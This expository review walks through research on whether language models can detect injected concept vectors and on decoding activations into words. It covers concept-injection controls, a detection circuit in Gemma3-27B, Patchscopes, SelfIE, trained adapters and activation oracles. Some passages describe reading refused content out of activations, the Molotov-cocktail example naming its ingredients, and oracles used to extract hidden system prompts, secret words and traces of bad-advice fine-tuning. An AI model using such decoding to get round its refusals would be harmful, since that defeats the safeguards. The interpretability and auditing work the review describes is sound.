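All of this assumes that a "yes" depends on the question, which may not be true in a small model. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026) told Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that they might inject a thought at a particular sentence. They injected a vector on that sentence's tokens and compared the scores the model gave to "YES" and "NO" as its next token. Without an injection, "NO" led by 3.96. The strongest injection at the bottom layer narrowed that lead by 3.19. After they subtracted the model's starting preference for "NO", this shift was enough to classify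 97.3% of trials correctly.

Then they injected the same vectors and asked questions such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The scores moved 3.22 towards "YES". Over 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts for the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999, and the average difference between them was about 0.01. The apparent detection was a side effect of the vector on any yes-or-no question. (A shift of 3.19 doesn't even overcome a lead of 3.96, so on average the model would still have answered "NO".)

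Larger models may differ, as Hahami and colleagues point out. Lederman and Mahowald asked their two models 20 unrelated questions while injecting concepts, and nearly all the answers that had been "no" stayed "no". The main exception in Qwen was "Do you have a special interest in fruits?", which it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time.

They also used the logit lens, a technique that applies the network's final step to an activation from an earlier layer to see which words that activation favours. On the unrelated questions, the injections mostly favoured "no" in the intermediate layers. On the question about injected thoughts, the injections strongly favoured "yes", often by a factor of 10 to 1,000 over the control, even on trials where the model then answered "no".

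Questions about penguins and the size of the sun are very unlike a question about an injected thought, so Lederman and Mahowald also wrote absurd questions in the same format as the real one, including the statement that half the trials would be controls. With a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen claimed to feel hands in 29% of its coherent replies. In 16.3%, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It said "yes" to the real question more often than to either of these at the same settings, so the format explains a good part of the "yes" rate but not all of it. A test that used only factual questions would have missed the format's effect.

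As a third kind of control, the researchers showed Qwen a transcript of the experiment and asked whether the other model had received an injection. The other model was fictional, and Qwen had received the vector. At many injection layers, Qwen answered "yes" about the other model as often as about itself. At early layers it answered "yes" about itself much more often, and an earlier version of the paper treated this gap as evidence that Qwen had direct access to its own state.

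Lederman and Mahowald have since lost confidence in that interpretation. The prompt with the transcript was much longer than the original one, and when they rewrote it so that the transcript was about Qwen itself, the rate of "yes" answers was just as low. With a short prompt about another model called "Chat", the rate rose again, though it often stayed below the rate for Qwen. Some of the gap between questions about Qwen and questions about another model therefore remains, but it depends so much on the wording of the prompt that it is hard to draw conclusions from.

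### Questions that "yes" cannot answer

Hahami and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the yes-or-no question. In one task, they listed ten sentences and injected a vector on the tokens of one. They told the model that one sentence contained an injected thought and had it complete a reply with that sentence's number. They moved the injection through all ten positions while keeping the sentences the same, so neither the wording nor a preference for certain numbers could produce a high score. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right sentence up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% expected by chance.

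In another task, they injected the vector into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. The model answered correctly up to 83% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, and did better when the strengths differed more. A uniform push towards "yes" cannot explain either result.

These are the best scores from a large sweep, and they come from injections in the first few layers. For injections beyond about layer 8 in the first task and layer 10 in the second, the model performed at chance. Hahami and colleagues explain that a late injection leaves the model too few layers to use the information before the output. In a version with five sentences and an injection at layer 2, every attention head in layer 3 increased its attention most towards the injected sentence. The right answer then emerged gradually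 and was readable with the logit lens on 28% of trials at layer 4 and 72% by layer 20, while the disturbance itself faded.

The tasks show that the model can compute something useful from a disturbance, but it is less clear that the model represents the disturbance as a change to its own state. The model could do well without such a representation if an injection makes a sentence attract attention and this attention makes the sentence's number a more likely answer. The model also doesn't have to discover that an injection has taken place, because the prompt contains that information.

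*Can LLMs Introspect?* raises a similar doubt about the yes-or-no task. The experimenters added trials in which the prompt alone pushed the model towards a concept, without any direct intervention on its activations. Four open-weight models often classified these trials as injections, even when explicitly told to distinguish the two. In Lindsey's design, "someone altered my activations" and "my current state is unusual" are true on the same trials, so the design can't separate them. The new trials suggest that the models respond to the state being unusual. If so, a model learns even less from detection than Lederman and Mahowald propose, since it learns neither what the anomaly contains nor whether an intervention or the text caused it.

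### Asking after the vector has gone

In *Latent Introspection*, Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues removed the vector before asking about it. They applied it to layers 21 to 42 of the 64-layer Qwen2.5-Coder-32B while the model processed a prewritten first exchange. They then added the question and the start of a reply, "The answer is", and measured the probability that the next word would be "yes".

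The model never samples a token while the vector is active, so it cannot infer the injection from something strange it has written. The rise to 39.9% with an explanatory document must therefore have come through the stored results for earlier tokens.

The logit lens also showed a difference between injected and normal trials that didn't appear in the model's answers. The difference emerged around layer 48 and peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% on injected trials. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald found a similar late drop in their much larger models. A model can therefore answer "no" even when its earlier layers distinguish injected from normal trials, although a strong "yes" at an intermediate layer isn't the same as a report.

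Answers to unambiguous factual questions shifted by less than 0.2 percentage points, and random vectors of the same length had almost no effect. But answers to questions that the model answers unreliably, such as whether snakes have eyelids, shifted by up to 25.8 points. Under several prompts, they shifted more than the answer to the question about injections. So an injection may shift many of the model's uncertain answers.

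To test identification, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues gave the model a numbered list of nine concepts and asked which one they had injected. They shuffled the list from trial to trial. A vector for "death" makes the word "death" more likely, but it doesn't favour any particular number, so this is a better test than asking for the word. They measured success by mutual information:

I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

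H is the uncertainty about the model's answer in bits, and the second term is the uncertainty that remains once the injected concept is known. The value is zero if the answers are unrelated to the injections. With nine equally common concepts, a perfect score is log₂ 9, or about 3.17 bits. The model scored 0.61 bits without the explanatory document, 1.05 with it, and 1.66 with the best of the 24 prompts tested. These scores come from layer 62, before the late drop.

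Accuracy varied widely between concepts, which the overall score does not show. With the explanatory document, the model chose "programming" on 99.7% of trials with the programming vector, but "programming" also made up 43% of its answers overall. It chose "bread" on only 0.2% of trials with the bread vector. The stored activations clearly carry information about some of the concepts, but a model that gives the same answer for many different injections is not identifying them very well.

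This study also contains the best evidence against treating detection and identification as fully separate. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, prompts that improved detection also tended to improve identification (the correlation was 0.68 over the 24 prompts), as we would expect if both relied on a common ability. Two larger models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B, showed no significant correlation. Even in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, detection was at chance with the prompt that gave the best identification.

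Lederman and Mahowald object that choosing the right concept from a list shows only that the effects of the injected vector persist, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this. The remaining effects of a "death" vector, for example, could lead the model to choose the right number from the list without detecting an injection.

The results also varied greatly with the wording of the prompt. The explanatory document that helped the main model brought Qwen2.5-72B to 88.6% accuracy but made Llama-3.3-70B claim an injection on 97% of the trials that had none. The main model reached its highest accuracy, 84%, when the prompt included meaningless filler text and asked vaguely whether some concept seemed particularly salient. But a model could answer that question correctly just because the concept was prominent, without noticing anything unusual about it.

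### Is there a single "yes" direction in Gemma3-27B?

Macar and colleagues went further than the other studies by looking for the parts of the network that produce the "yes". They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B at layer 37 of 62, at strength 4, and ran 100 trials for each. The average detection rate was 38.2%, but the model detected 55 concepts at least 90% of the time, including garlic, which it detected in every trial. It never detected 63 others, including silk and mirrors.

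The researchers found no false positives with the trial numbers they used in the prompt, 1 to 10. When they wrote "Trial 30" instead, the model reliably reported apples.

The content of a vector therefore has a great deal to do with whether the model detects it. A dull explanation would be that some vectors happen to point along a direction that makes the model say "yes", and others don't. To test this, Macar and colleagues divided the concepts into 242 that the model detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They took the direction d, of length one, from the average of the second group to the average of the first, and split each concept vector v into two parts:

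v = (v · d)d + r

The first part is the component of v along d, and r is the rest of v. They then swapped one part at a time with the matching part from a random concept in the other group. If d fully explained the results, swapping the first part would reverse them and swapping r would not change them.

The two swaps had effects of similar size. For concepts the model usually detected, swapping the part along d lowered the detection rate from 66.1% to 39.0%, and swapping r lowered it to 44.4%. For the other group, the same swaps raised the rate from 8.8% to 34.2% and 32.8%, respectively. The direction d is important, but much of the signal lies outside it.

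They also tested opposite directions by injecting A − B and then B − A for pairs of concepts A and B. The model detected both injections in 23.3% of cases when the pair came from concepts it usually detected, and in 3.2% when the pair came from concepts it did not usually detect. A single direction controlling detection could not explain the cases where both succeeded, because one injection would push towards "yes" and the other away from it. Lindsey had seen a hint of this in Opus 4.1, which noticed reversed concept vectors about as well as the originals. Responding to a push in either direction requires a nonlinear computation, such as one that depends on how far an activation has moved.

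### From the injected vector to the answer

To locate this computation, Macar and colleagues replaced the output of one block at a time with its average from runs without an injection. Replacing the output of the feed-forward block at layer 45 had the largest effect, cutting detection from 39.0% to 24.2%. No individual attention head made a noticeable difference.

They then examined the feed-forward blocks with transcoders, which are auxiliary networks that approximate a block's computation using many features. Each feature tends to be active on a recognisable kind of text. Two groups of features, which the researchers call gates and evidence carriers, turned out to be important.

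The gates are active on trials with no injection, and they produce the default answer by pushing the model towards "no". To find them, the researchers scored each feature by multiplying its activation by how strongly its output favours "Yes" over "No", and took the 200 with the most negative scores. Many of these features are also active in ordinary text just before or during a negative answer to a question.

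An injection at layer 37 activates the evidence carriers, which are most common at layer 38. They become more active as the injection gets stronger. There are hundreds of thousands of them, and each responds most strongly to its own direction. Some are closely related to the injected concept, such as a feature for geological terms that responds to "granite". Others respond to interjections and abrupt changes of subject in informal writing.

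The carriers then suppress the gates, which lie mostly in layers 45 to 61. The most important gate, at layer 45, is most active when there is no injection and becomes less active as the researchers strengthen a vector or its reverse. This can explain why injecting either of two opposite directions can lead the model to report an injection. One set of carriers responds to A − B and another to B − A, and both sets suppress the same gate. Once the gates are suppressed enough, they stop pushing the model towards "no", and it can answer "yes".

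Two tests give strong evidence that the gates affect detection. When the researchers injected a concept but reset the gates to their values from a run without an injection, detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the gates' values from injected runs into runs with no injection, the model claimed detection up to 25.1% of the time. The 200 features that most favoured "yes" had no such effect in either test, so the model says "yes" mainly because something has suppressed its "no" response.

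Resetting the gates affected naming much less than detection. Forced identification fell only from 57.7% to 46.2%, so most of the information about the concept reaches the answer by another route. Macar and colleagues conclude that naming relies on mechanisms in later layers that overlap only weakly with those for detection.

This circuit would also explain how detection can depend on the concept but reveal little about it. Different concepts activate different carriers, and the model doesn't detect a concept that activates too few of them. But the carriers all suppress the same small set of gates, so a suppressed gate doesn't indicate which carriers were active.

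The carriers are harder to isolate than the gates. Resetting all the carriers for the main gate roughly doubled its activity, which confirms that they normally suppress it. But resetting only the highest-ranked carriers reduced detection modestly, as one might expect if each contributes a little. The account also comes from a single model, because few open models have the transcoders this work requires. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues saw a late drop in "yes" in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B that the gates might cause, but they have not tested this.

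### Preference training creates the difference

The base version of Gemma3-27B answers "yes" on 42.3% of trials without an injection and about as often on trials with one. Its main gate also shows the upside-down V only weakly. So the ability to distinguish the two kinds of trial develops during later training. To find out when, Macar and colleagues studied OLMo-3.1-32B, whose developers have published a copy from each training stage.

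After the first stage it learns by supervised fine-tuning, in which it imitates good answers to users' requests. This did not help. At the setting they report, the detection rate minus the false positive rate was −11.5 percentage points, so the model claimed detection more often when there was nothing to detect. (The rule that garbled replies count as "no" may account for some of this, since injections garble replies.) The next stage was direct preference optimization, or DPO. It trains the model on pairs of answers to the same request, one better than the other, and minimises

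−log σ( β [ log(π(y₊)/π₀(y₊)) − log(π(y₋)/π₀(y₋)) ] )

where y₊ is the better answer and y₋ the worse one, π is the probability the model now gives an answer, π₀ is the probability it gave before this training, σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β is a constant. The loss falls as the model comes to favour the better answer over the worse one more than it used to. After this stage false positives were close to zero, and the difference between the two rates was +9.8 points.

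The researchers then trained the supervised version themselves on 5,000 pairs, varying the method:

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate |
|---|---|
| DPO | +14.4 points |
| DPO with better and worse assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with better and worse reversed | −21.8 |
| Imitating only the better answers | −13.5 |

Another method that contrasts the two answers did as well as DPO, at +14.3. The benefit therefore comes from the comparison rather than from good examples alone. The subject of the examples mattered little, since pairs about mathematics alone, code alone or any other single subject in the data gave a positive difference. This training was not designed to teach the model about injections, unlike the fine-tuning other researchers have used to teach the task directly.

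Even after the most successful training, OLMo both detected and correctly named the concept on only about 7% of injection trials. When the researchers applied DPO to the base version of Gemma, the best difference was +4.6 points, compared with +38.2 for the version Google released, so Google's training must include something else that matters. Other parts of later training can reduce detection. Models that learn to refuse requests also seem to learn to deny having internal states, which suppresses some correct reports. Macar and colleagues did not establish how learning to prefer one answer over another produces the gates.

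## Patchscopes and SelfIE: copying an activation into a prompt that asks what it means

In patched self-decoding, the experimenter picks an activation for the model to put into words, so the model doesn't have to notice anything. Ghandeharioun and colleagues published one version, Patchscopes, in 2024, and Chen and colleagues published another, SelfIE (self-interpretation of embeddings), the same year. Neither group trained the model to describe activations. Most newer methods involve some training, and the original experiments used models from 2021 to 2023, so their scores are now mostly of historical interest. But researchers still use the basic operation and some of the original scoring practices.

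### What a Patchscope specifies

Four choices pick out the activation to describe: a source prompt S, a token position i in that prompt, the model M that processes it, and a layer ℓ. Five more determine what happens next. The experimenter chooses an inspection prompt T, a position i* in it, a verbalizer M* (the model that will write the description), an insertion layer ℓ*, and a function f that may transform the activation on the way. While M* processes T, the experimenter makes one replacement:

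h*(i*, ℓ*) ← f( h(i, ℓ) )

Here h is an activation from the first run, and h* is the activation it overwrites in the second. In the simplest case, M* is the same model as M and f leaves the activation unchanged. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call everything on the receiving side the "target", including the model, which is confusing because "target model" can also mean the model under study.

The experimenter makes all nine choices. The model doesn't select the state it describes, and it can't indicate that a different layer or token would have been more informative.

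The logit lens, which applies the network's final step to an activation h from an earlier layer, is a special case. That step multiplies the activation by a matrix W_U to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, and turns the scores into probabilities:

p = softmax( W_U h )

This is a Patchscope with ℓ* set to the last layer and f leaving h unchanged. No attention blocks remain after the insertion, so the activation can't mix with anything from T, and the wording of T therefore makes no difference. A variant called the tuned lens uses f(h) = Ah + b, with A and b fitted to approximate the last-layer activation. Both methods can only score a single next token. If the activation is inserted at an earlier layer, the remaining layers can combine it with T, so the model can follow the instructions in T and write whole sentences.

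Ghandeharioun and colleagues first tried this on the logit lens's task, predicting the model's final output from an intermediate activation. Their inspection prompt was a list of random tokens, each followed by an arrow and the same token again, to encourage the verbalizer to repeat whatever came last. They inserted each activation at the layer it came from. In four models with 6 to 13 billion parameters, this recovered the model's real prediction more often than the logit lens or the tuned lens from layer 10 upwards, with a gain of up to 98% in layers 18 to 22. In the first ten layers, every method did badly, and the tuned lens was slightly ahead.

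### "Diana, Princess of Wales", layer by layer

The best demonstration of the method uses Vicuna 13B, a chat model built on Meta's first LLaMA. The source prompt is "Diana, Princess of Wales", and the activation comes from its last token, "Wales". The inspection prompt is the list of described names that begins "Syria: Country in the Middle East" and ends with a comma and the letter x. Ghandeharioun and colleagues replaced the activation on x with the one from "Wales", at the same layer, and let the model continue.

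| Layer | Vicuna's description |
|---|---|
| 1–2 | "Country in the United Kingdom" |
| 3 | "Country in Europe" |
| 4 | "Title held by female sovereigns in their own right or by queens consort" |
| 5 | "Title given to the wife of the Prince of Wales (and later King)" |
| 6 | "Diana, Princess of Wales (1961-1997), the first wife of Prince Charles", followed by a remark on her beauty and humanitarian work |

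This sequence fits how attention works. At the bottom of the network, the activation on "Wales" reflects little more than that word. Each layer's attention block can add information from earlier tokens, and by layer 6 the activation contains enough to identify the person. The prompt in the second run didn't mention Diana, so her identity must have come from the activation. But the later layers of that run may have supplied the dates and the marriage.

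Some of the intermediate descriptions probably reflect the inspection prompt more than the activation. Given the activation on the last token of "Alexander the Great", Pythia 12B produces Great Britain at layer 1, something like the Great Depression at layers 2 and 3, Wall Street at layer 4 and Alexander at layer 5. At layer 1 the activation mostly carries the word "Great". The verbalizer adds "Britain" because the prompt's format requires a name with a description, and "Britain" is a common way to finish the name. The prompt also gives no example of an entry too incomplete to describe. The layer 1 output is therefore not good evidence that Pythia thinks of Britain before Alexander.

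Ghandeharioun and colleagues measured the trend by comparing Vicuna's descriptions of 400 entities with short Wikipedia descriptions, using a word-overlap score. The scores rose through the first five layers, then slowly fell, and were much lower for obscure entities than for famous ones.

The fall may come from the placeholder, the letter x. When an activation is inserted at layer 7, the first six layers have already processed the x at that position, and every token the model writes afterwards can still attend to those results. Ghandeharioun and colleagues call this placeholder contamination. When the activation comes from the name "Paris Hilton", Vicuna describes a hotel company at layer 4 and a socialite at layers 5 and 6, but at layer 7 it writes "Placeholder for a variable or concept", which accurately describes x. In a later guide to the method, Hussein and colleagues suggest placing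 the placeholder late in the prompt and, for open-ended descriptions, inserting the activation at an earlier layer than it came from. They offer these as rules of thumb and say that a complicated inspection prompt may require trying many configurations.

The verbalizer can also be a different model. With Vicuna 13B as the verbalizer, descriptions of activations from Vicuna 7B were generally better than the smaller model's descriptions of its own. A good description is therefore no sign of privileged access. (The same trick didn't help with Pythia, where the smaller model was already the better describer.)

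### When any layer will do

The main comparison in the Patchscopes paper tests whether the activations of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, carry particular facts. The source prompts are Wikipedia extracts that mention a subject such as the United States. The experimenters used the activation at "States" to replace the one at x in "The largest city in x", then checked whether "New York City" appeared in the next 20 tokens. They kept only facts that GPT-J could produce from an ordinary prompt. The baseline was a linear probe, a simple classifier trained to pick the right answer from an activation.

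The Patchscope did significantly better than the probe on six of 12 kinds of fact and significantly worse on one. It correctly identified a company's chief executive 47.8% of the time, compared with 5.0% for the probe, and a country's currency 51.0% of the time, compared with 17.7%. The probe was better at naming the broader category an object belongs to, at 65.6% compared with 54.8%.

The probe was a weak baseline because half of the tasks had fewer than 40 examples to train and test it on. It could also only choose among answers it had seen in training. If only one company in the data has a certain chief executive, the probe can't give that name when the example is held out for testing. The Patchscope can use the whole vocabulary, which is a real advantage of the method, but these results are little evidence of how much a well-trained probe could have read from the same activations.

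The scoring rule matters more. For each source layer, the experimenters inserted the activation at every possible layer of the second run, and they counted a success if any of those insertions produced the answer. The probe made one prediction per source layer. Suppose there are 30 insertion layers, and each yields the right answer 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least one succeeds is

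1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

Neighbouring layers tend to succeed and fail together, so the real inflation must be smaller than this, but it could still be large. The paper also maps the success rate for each fixed pair of source and insertion layers, and success is highest when both are in the early to middle part of the network. These maps are a better guide to how a single setting performs than the headline accuracy.

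The rule is defensible for testing whether a fact can be decoded from an activation at all. It's a poor guide to how well the method would work for someone who doesn't know the answer, because that person would get 30 descriptions, many of them different, and have no answer key for choosing which one to believe.

The paper's last experiment uses an even more generous scoring rule. Vicuna 13B often fails on questions that combine two facts it knows, such as who currently runs the company that created Visual Basic Script. Ghandeharioun and colleagues took the activation at the end of the question, where the model has probably worked out "Microsoft", and copied it back to just before the description of the company. The model then answered 50% of the questions correctly, compared with 19.57% unaided and 35.71% when told to think step by step. But there were only 46 questions, and the step-by-step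 baseline seems to cover fewer, since no whole number out of 46 gives 35.71%. A patched answer also counted as correct if any pair of source and insertion layers worked. With 40 layers, that gives 1,600 attempts per question, while each baseline had one. The experimenters also used their knowledge of each question's structure to decide where to patch. They present the result as a proof of concept, which seems right.

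### Summarizing a message that nobody wrote

Chen and colleagues worked mainly with LLaMA-2-70B-Chat, which has 80 layers. They inserted the five copies of the activation at layer 3, over blank tokens in the user's message. The opening "Sure, I'll summarize your message:" then led the model to summarize a message that contained no text.

Their main test with known answers uses TextWorld, a program that generates text adventures. One passage describes a player looking around a bedroom with a closed wooden door. The experimenters copied the activation from the last mention of the door and had the model choose between "open" and "closed", in random order. They had filtered the data so that a probe given only the object, or only the passage, could do no better than guess, so the model probably didn't succeed just by assuming that doors are usually closed.

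Over 3,400 test cases, SelfIE scored roughly 60% to 80%, depending on the layer the activation came from, about as well as a linear probe trained on 100 examples. This is a respectable result for a method with no training. Chen and colleagues describe it as recovering 60% to 80% of the information about the object's state, however, and that is too generous, because guessing already gives 50%. If errors are equally common in both directions, an accuracy of 80% on an even two-way choice conveys

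1 − H(0.8) ≈ 0.28 bits

out of a possible 1, where H(0.8) is the uncertainty that remains about the door once the model has answered.

Here too, accuracy depended on the insertion layer. It was generally higher when the activation was inserted below layer 20, presumably because a later insertion leaves too few layers to carry the information to the answer. Smaller models did worse, largely because they didn't follow the instructions. The 7B version replied with neither of the two options 27.17% of the time, compared with 3.84% for the 70B version, and the accuracies were similar once the experimenters removed those replies. A model can therefore score low because it is bad at the task, even if its activations contain the answer.

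Much of the paper consists of demonstrations with no known correct answer to check the decoding against. In one, a user asks how to build a Molotov cocktail and the model refuses. Chen and colleagues then decode activations from the user's question, starting the reply with "Sure, the materials mentioned in the message are:", and get lists that include a glass bottle, gasoline and a cloth wick. They conclude that safety training has hidden harmful knowledge without removing it. The model evidently does know the ingredients, but the demonstration doesn't show that it had retrieved any of them while it was refusing. The question contains the words "Molotov cocktail", and an activation that carried only that name would produce the same list when placed in a prompt that asks for materials.

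Chen and colleagues got better evidence by using the descriptions to decide how to edit the model. They told LLaMA that it must value humans above aliens, and it put humans first in all 100 scenarios they gave it. They then edited layer 6 to turn one chosen activation into another, which the model had described in terms of the equal worth of all individuals. After this edit, the model treated the two species as equal in 96 of the 100 scenarios, compared with one when the experimenters chose the activations at random. The target activation clearly carried an idea of equality that the model could use. But it came from a sentence saying that aliens should be treated as equals, so the experimenters could have guessed this without a description.

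### How strongly to insert a direction

Kharlapenko and colleagues applied the method to features from sparse autoencoders, which are learned directions meant to stand for single concepts. The usual way to label such a feature is to collect the texts that activate it most and have another language model look for a pattern. The researchers instead inserted the direction itself in place of X and asked the model what the word "X" means. An activation copied from a text already has a size, but experimenters have to choose one for a learned direction. The size that avoided both contradictory and vague answers varied from feature to feature.

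They generated 32 explanations per feature in Gemma 2B, a small Google model, at scales from 0 to 200, and looked for a way to find the good ones automatically. One measure, self-similarity, is the cosine similarity between the feature and the activation on the last token of the prompt, at layer 16. A high value suggests that the inserted direction has reached the position from which the model starts its answer. But self-similarity keeps rising after the explanations have turned generic. The other measure is the entropy of the model's first answer token, in other words how unsure the model is about what to write first, and it tends to rise when the explanations degrade. They combined the two:

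score = α · self-similarity − (1 − α) · entropy

where α sets the balance. This put the best scale among the top three more often than either measure alone.

Llama 70B judged that the explanations agreed with the existing automatic labels for about 51% of features when given all 32 explanations, and about 54% when given the top three. Kharlapenko and colleagues checked 100 of the disagreements by hand to see which was right. On a lenient standard, the self-explanation alone was right in 33 cases and the label alone in nine. On a stricter standard, the counts were 20 and 21. They acknowledge that matching the labels is not a demanding test, because GPT-3.5 wrote them from only a few examples each.

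Some explanations fail because the prompt is a question about meaning, so the model gives a meaning even when the feature stands for a spelling. For example, one feature is active on words that begin with "Char". The model explained it as a gift, apparently by way of "charity", and as something pleasant or charming. Both are sensible definitions of words that start with those letters, but they wouldn't lead a reader to the spelling pattern. A prompt to repeat "X" four times worked better for features of this kind.

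### Training the input and leaving the model alone

In 2026, Pepper and colleagues replaced the search for a good scale with a small amount of training. Before inserting a vector h, they apply

f(h) = αh + b

where α is a single number and b, the bias, is a vector of the same length as h. For Llama-3.1-8B that makes 4,097 trainable numbers, and everything in the language model itself stays fixed. The training data are vectors with known descriptions, either concept vectors for Wikipedia topics or autoencoder features with their automatic labels. Training adjusts α and b so that the frozen model becomes more likely to write the known description.

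On topics left out of training, the untrained method's descriptions pointed to the right article among about 50,000 in 1.3% of cases, even with the best of six scales. Using α and b raised this to 79.4%, and replacing α with a full matrix raised it to 93.7%.

Most of the improvement in training loss comes from b. On autoencoder features, learning only the scale lowered the loss from 4.83 to 4.54. Adding b brought it down to 1.79, close to the best result of 1.62 from any of their adapters, so b accounts for about 85% of the total gain. Yet b is the same for every vector and can't carry any information about whether the topic is bread or silk. When Pepper and colleagues inserted it with no vector at all, the model wrote generic descriptions in the style of the training labels. The bias works something like a better-worded question. (The 85% refers to how probable the model finds the labels,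 and a good part of that is surely their style. It doesn't mean that b supplies 85% of the accuracy.)

The vector already contained the topic, and the frozen model could name it, but the original prompt and scale rarely got the model to do so. A bad description from an untrained Patchscope is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing from the vector.

The adapter can describe autoencoder features better than the labels it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues tested a label by having the model write short texts that fit it and counting how often the feature was active on them. In Llama-3.3-70B, the adapter's descriptions succeeded 69.7% of the time, the original labels 50.0% and the untrained method 48.1%. Adding five paraphrases of each label, a fairer comparison because it gives the labels some variety too, raised their score to 60.4%. The adapter can outperform its training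 data because it has too few parameters to memorize the mistakes in individual labels, so it learns what the labels have in common. In one example, which the researchers admit they picked for effect, the original label was "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which fit 2% of the time. The untrained method produced a description of a small hill or mound of earth, while the adapter described event listeners and callback functions in code, which fit every time.

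They also handled the problem of multiple attempts more carefully than most. With six candidate labels per feature, the best score would tend to be inflated by chance, even if all six labels were identical. They therefore used one round of scoring to choose the best candidate and reported its score from a second round.

Others fine-tune the verbalizer itself. On the Wikipedia topics, this reached 81.6%, close to the 82.9% of a trained adapter. But a fine-tuned verbalizer is no longer identical to the model it describes, so it doesn't explain itself in the strictest sense. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) points out this limitation in its own method.

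The hardest test in the study uses ordinary activations again. Llama-3.1-8B completes "The author of the novel The Republic was born in the city of" with "Athens", and neither the prompt nor the answer mentions Plato. Pepper and colleagues looked for the missing name in descriptions of the model's activations for 500 such questions, all of which it answers correctly without written reasoning. They found the name for 91.0% of the questions with the adapter and 56.4% without training.

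These figures again count a question as a success if the name appears in any one of its descriptions. The experimenters decoded 32 layers at 20 token positions, ten times each, producing 6,400 descriptions per question. On the questions where both methods succeeded, the name appeared in 4.26% of the adapter's descriptions and 0.38% of the untrained method's, or about 270 and 24 out of 6,400. Many of the misses were unavoidable, since the model can't identify Plato before it has processed "Republic". At its best single layer, the adapter found the name for 73.0% of questions, compared with 67.0% for the best linear probe.

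Pepper and colleagues interpret this as revealing reasoning that doesn't appear in the model's output. But in at least some cases, the verbalizer may have inferred Plato itself. Given an activation that represented only *The Republic*, it could easily produce "a dialogue by Plato", and that would count as a success whether or not the model had represented Plato when computing the answer "Athens". To tell these possibilities apart, we need to know what the verbalizer would have produced from the source text alone.

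## Activation oracles and natural language autoencoders: training a copy to read activations

Pepper and colleagues' adapter left the language model unchanged. Other researchers train the verbalizer, usually starting from a copy of the target model. Their main difficulty is that nobody has a collection of activations with correct descriptions to train it on. Activation oracles learn from questions whose answers the researchers already know from the text. Natural language autoencoders don't need known answers, because each description is scored by how well a second network can rebuild the activation from it.

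### Questions with known answers

*LatentQA*, by Alexander Pan, Lijie Chen and Jacob Steinhardt, introduced the question-answering approach in 2024. To make a training example, the researchers gave a model an instruction that fixed some aspect of its behaviour and recorded activations from the conversation. They paired the activations with a question and answer about that aspect, then fine-tuned a second model, the decoder, to answer the question from the activations. In one example, a user tells the assistant to construct a paradox about quantum mechanics in its next response, then asks whether it has any thought-provoking idea to discuss. The researchers ask the decoder how the assistant engages the user, and the right answer mentions quantum paradoxes.

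The trained decoder did better than competing probes at uncovering hidden system prompts, the instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. But a language model had written the training answers by looking at the instructions, without knowing what the activations contained. If an answer is true of the conversation but missing from the activations, the decoder can only learn to guess. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (*Building Better Activation Oracles*, 2026) think this happens often and that the dataset may reward vague or invented answers.

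### How an activation oracle takes its input

In *Activation Oracles* (December 2025), Karvonen, Chua and colleagues extended this training to a much wider range of questions. They made oracles from Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.3-70B and Claude Haiku 3.5. Each oracle is a copy of its target model with a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that the researchers train while keeping the original weights fixed.

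The inspection prompt gives the number of the layer the activations came from, then one placeholder for each activation, then a question. With three activations from layer 18, it might read "Layer 18: ? ? ? Is this a positive sentiment?" The first three question marks are the placeholders. After the oracle's second layer has processed the prompt, the vector at each placeholder changes:

r_k becomes r_k + s‖r_k‖ · h_k/‖h_k‖

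Here r_k is the oracle's own vector at placeholder k, h_k is the activation from the target model, the double bars denote a vector's length, and s is a strength, normally 1. With s = 1, if r_k has length 10 and h_k has length 300, the vector added to r_k has length 10 and points in the direction of h_k. This rescaling keeps the input in a range the oracle can handle, whatever layer or model the activation came from, but it removes any information in the activation's length.

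The operation is an addition, as in concept injection, but its purpose is to get a description of the activation. Karvonen and colleagues had tried replacing r_k, as LatentQA does. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech, 2026) reports that replacement made the vectors at these positions grow by about five orders of magnitude during training.

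The oracles were trained on about a million examples of three tasks. The first used LatentQA's questions about instructions. The second turned seven existing classification datasets into yes-or-no questions, such as whether a statement is true. In the third, the oracle received activations from up to 20 consecutive tokens and had to predict up to 20 tokens that came before or after them. This last task needs no labels, so researchers can generate as many examples as they like from ordinary text. With the total held at 400,000 examples, a mixture with 60% token prediction did better on most measures than one with none.

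### Secret words and traces of fine-tuning

Karvonen and colleagues trained the oracles using activations only from the original models, then tested them on fine-tuned versions, where the information of interest was in the new weights and not in the prompt.

One test used 20 versions of Gemma-2-9B, each trained to play Taboo by giving hints about its own secret word, such as "moon", without saying it. The researchers collected activations on prompts that didn't mention the word, then asked the oracle what the word was. The oracle was right 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that uses the model's internals. The margin was smaller, 59% to 52%, on a task where Llama-3.3-70B followed instructions hidden in an encoded string.

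On one of the three secret-keeping tasks, the oracle did worse than a method that uses only the target model's output, not its activations. The best output-only method was to have the target model finish a user's message that began with words like "The secret is".

The oracles could also describe the effects of fine-tuning. Karvonen and colleagues trained six models to give risky financial advice, bad medical advice or dangerous advice about extreme sports, mixing in enough ordinary chat that the models mostly behaved well on other subjects. They ran the same harmless prompts through the original and fine-tuned models and gave the oracle the difference in activations. The oracle had not been trained on such differences, but its descriptions helped an automated auditor identify the subject of the bad advice. An existing method did equally well but needed tuning for each task. The oracles also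 recovered some invented biographical facts from fine-tuned models, though much less reliably.

### Answers rebuilt from the surrounding text

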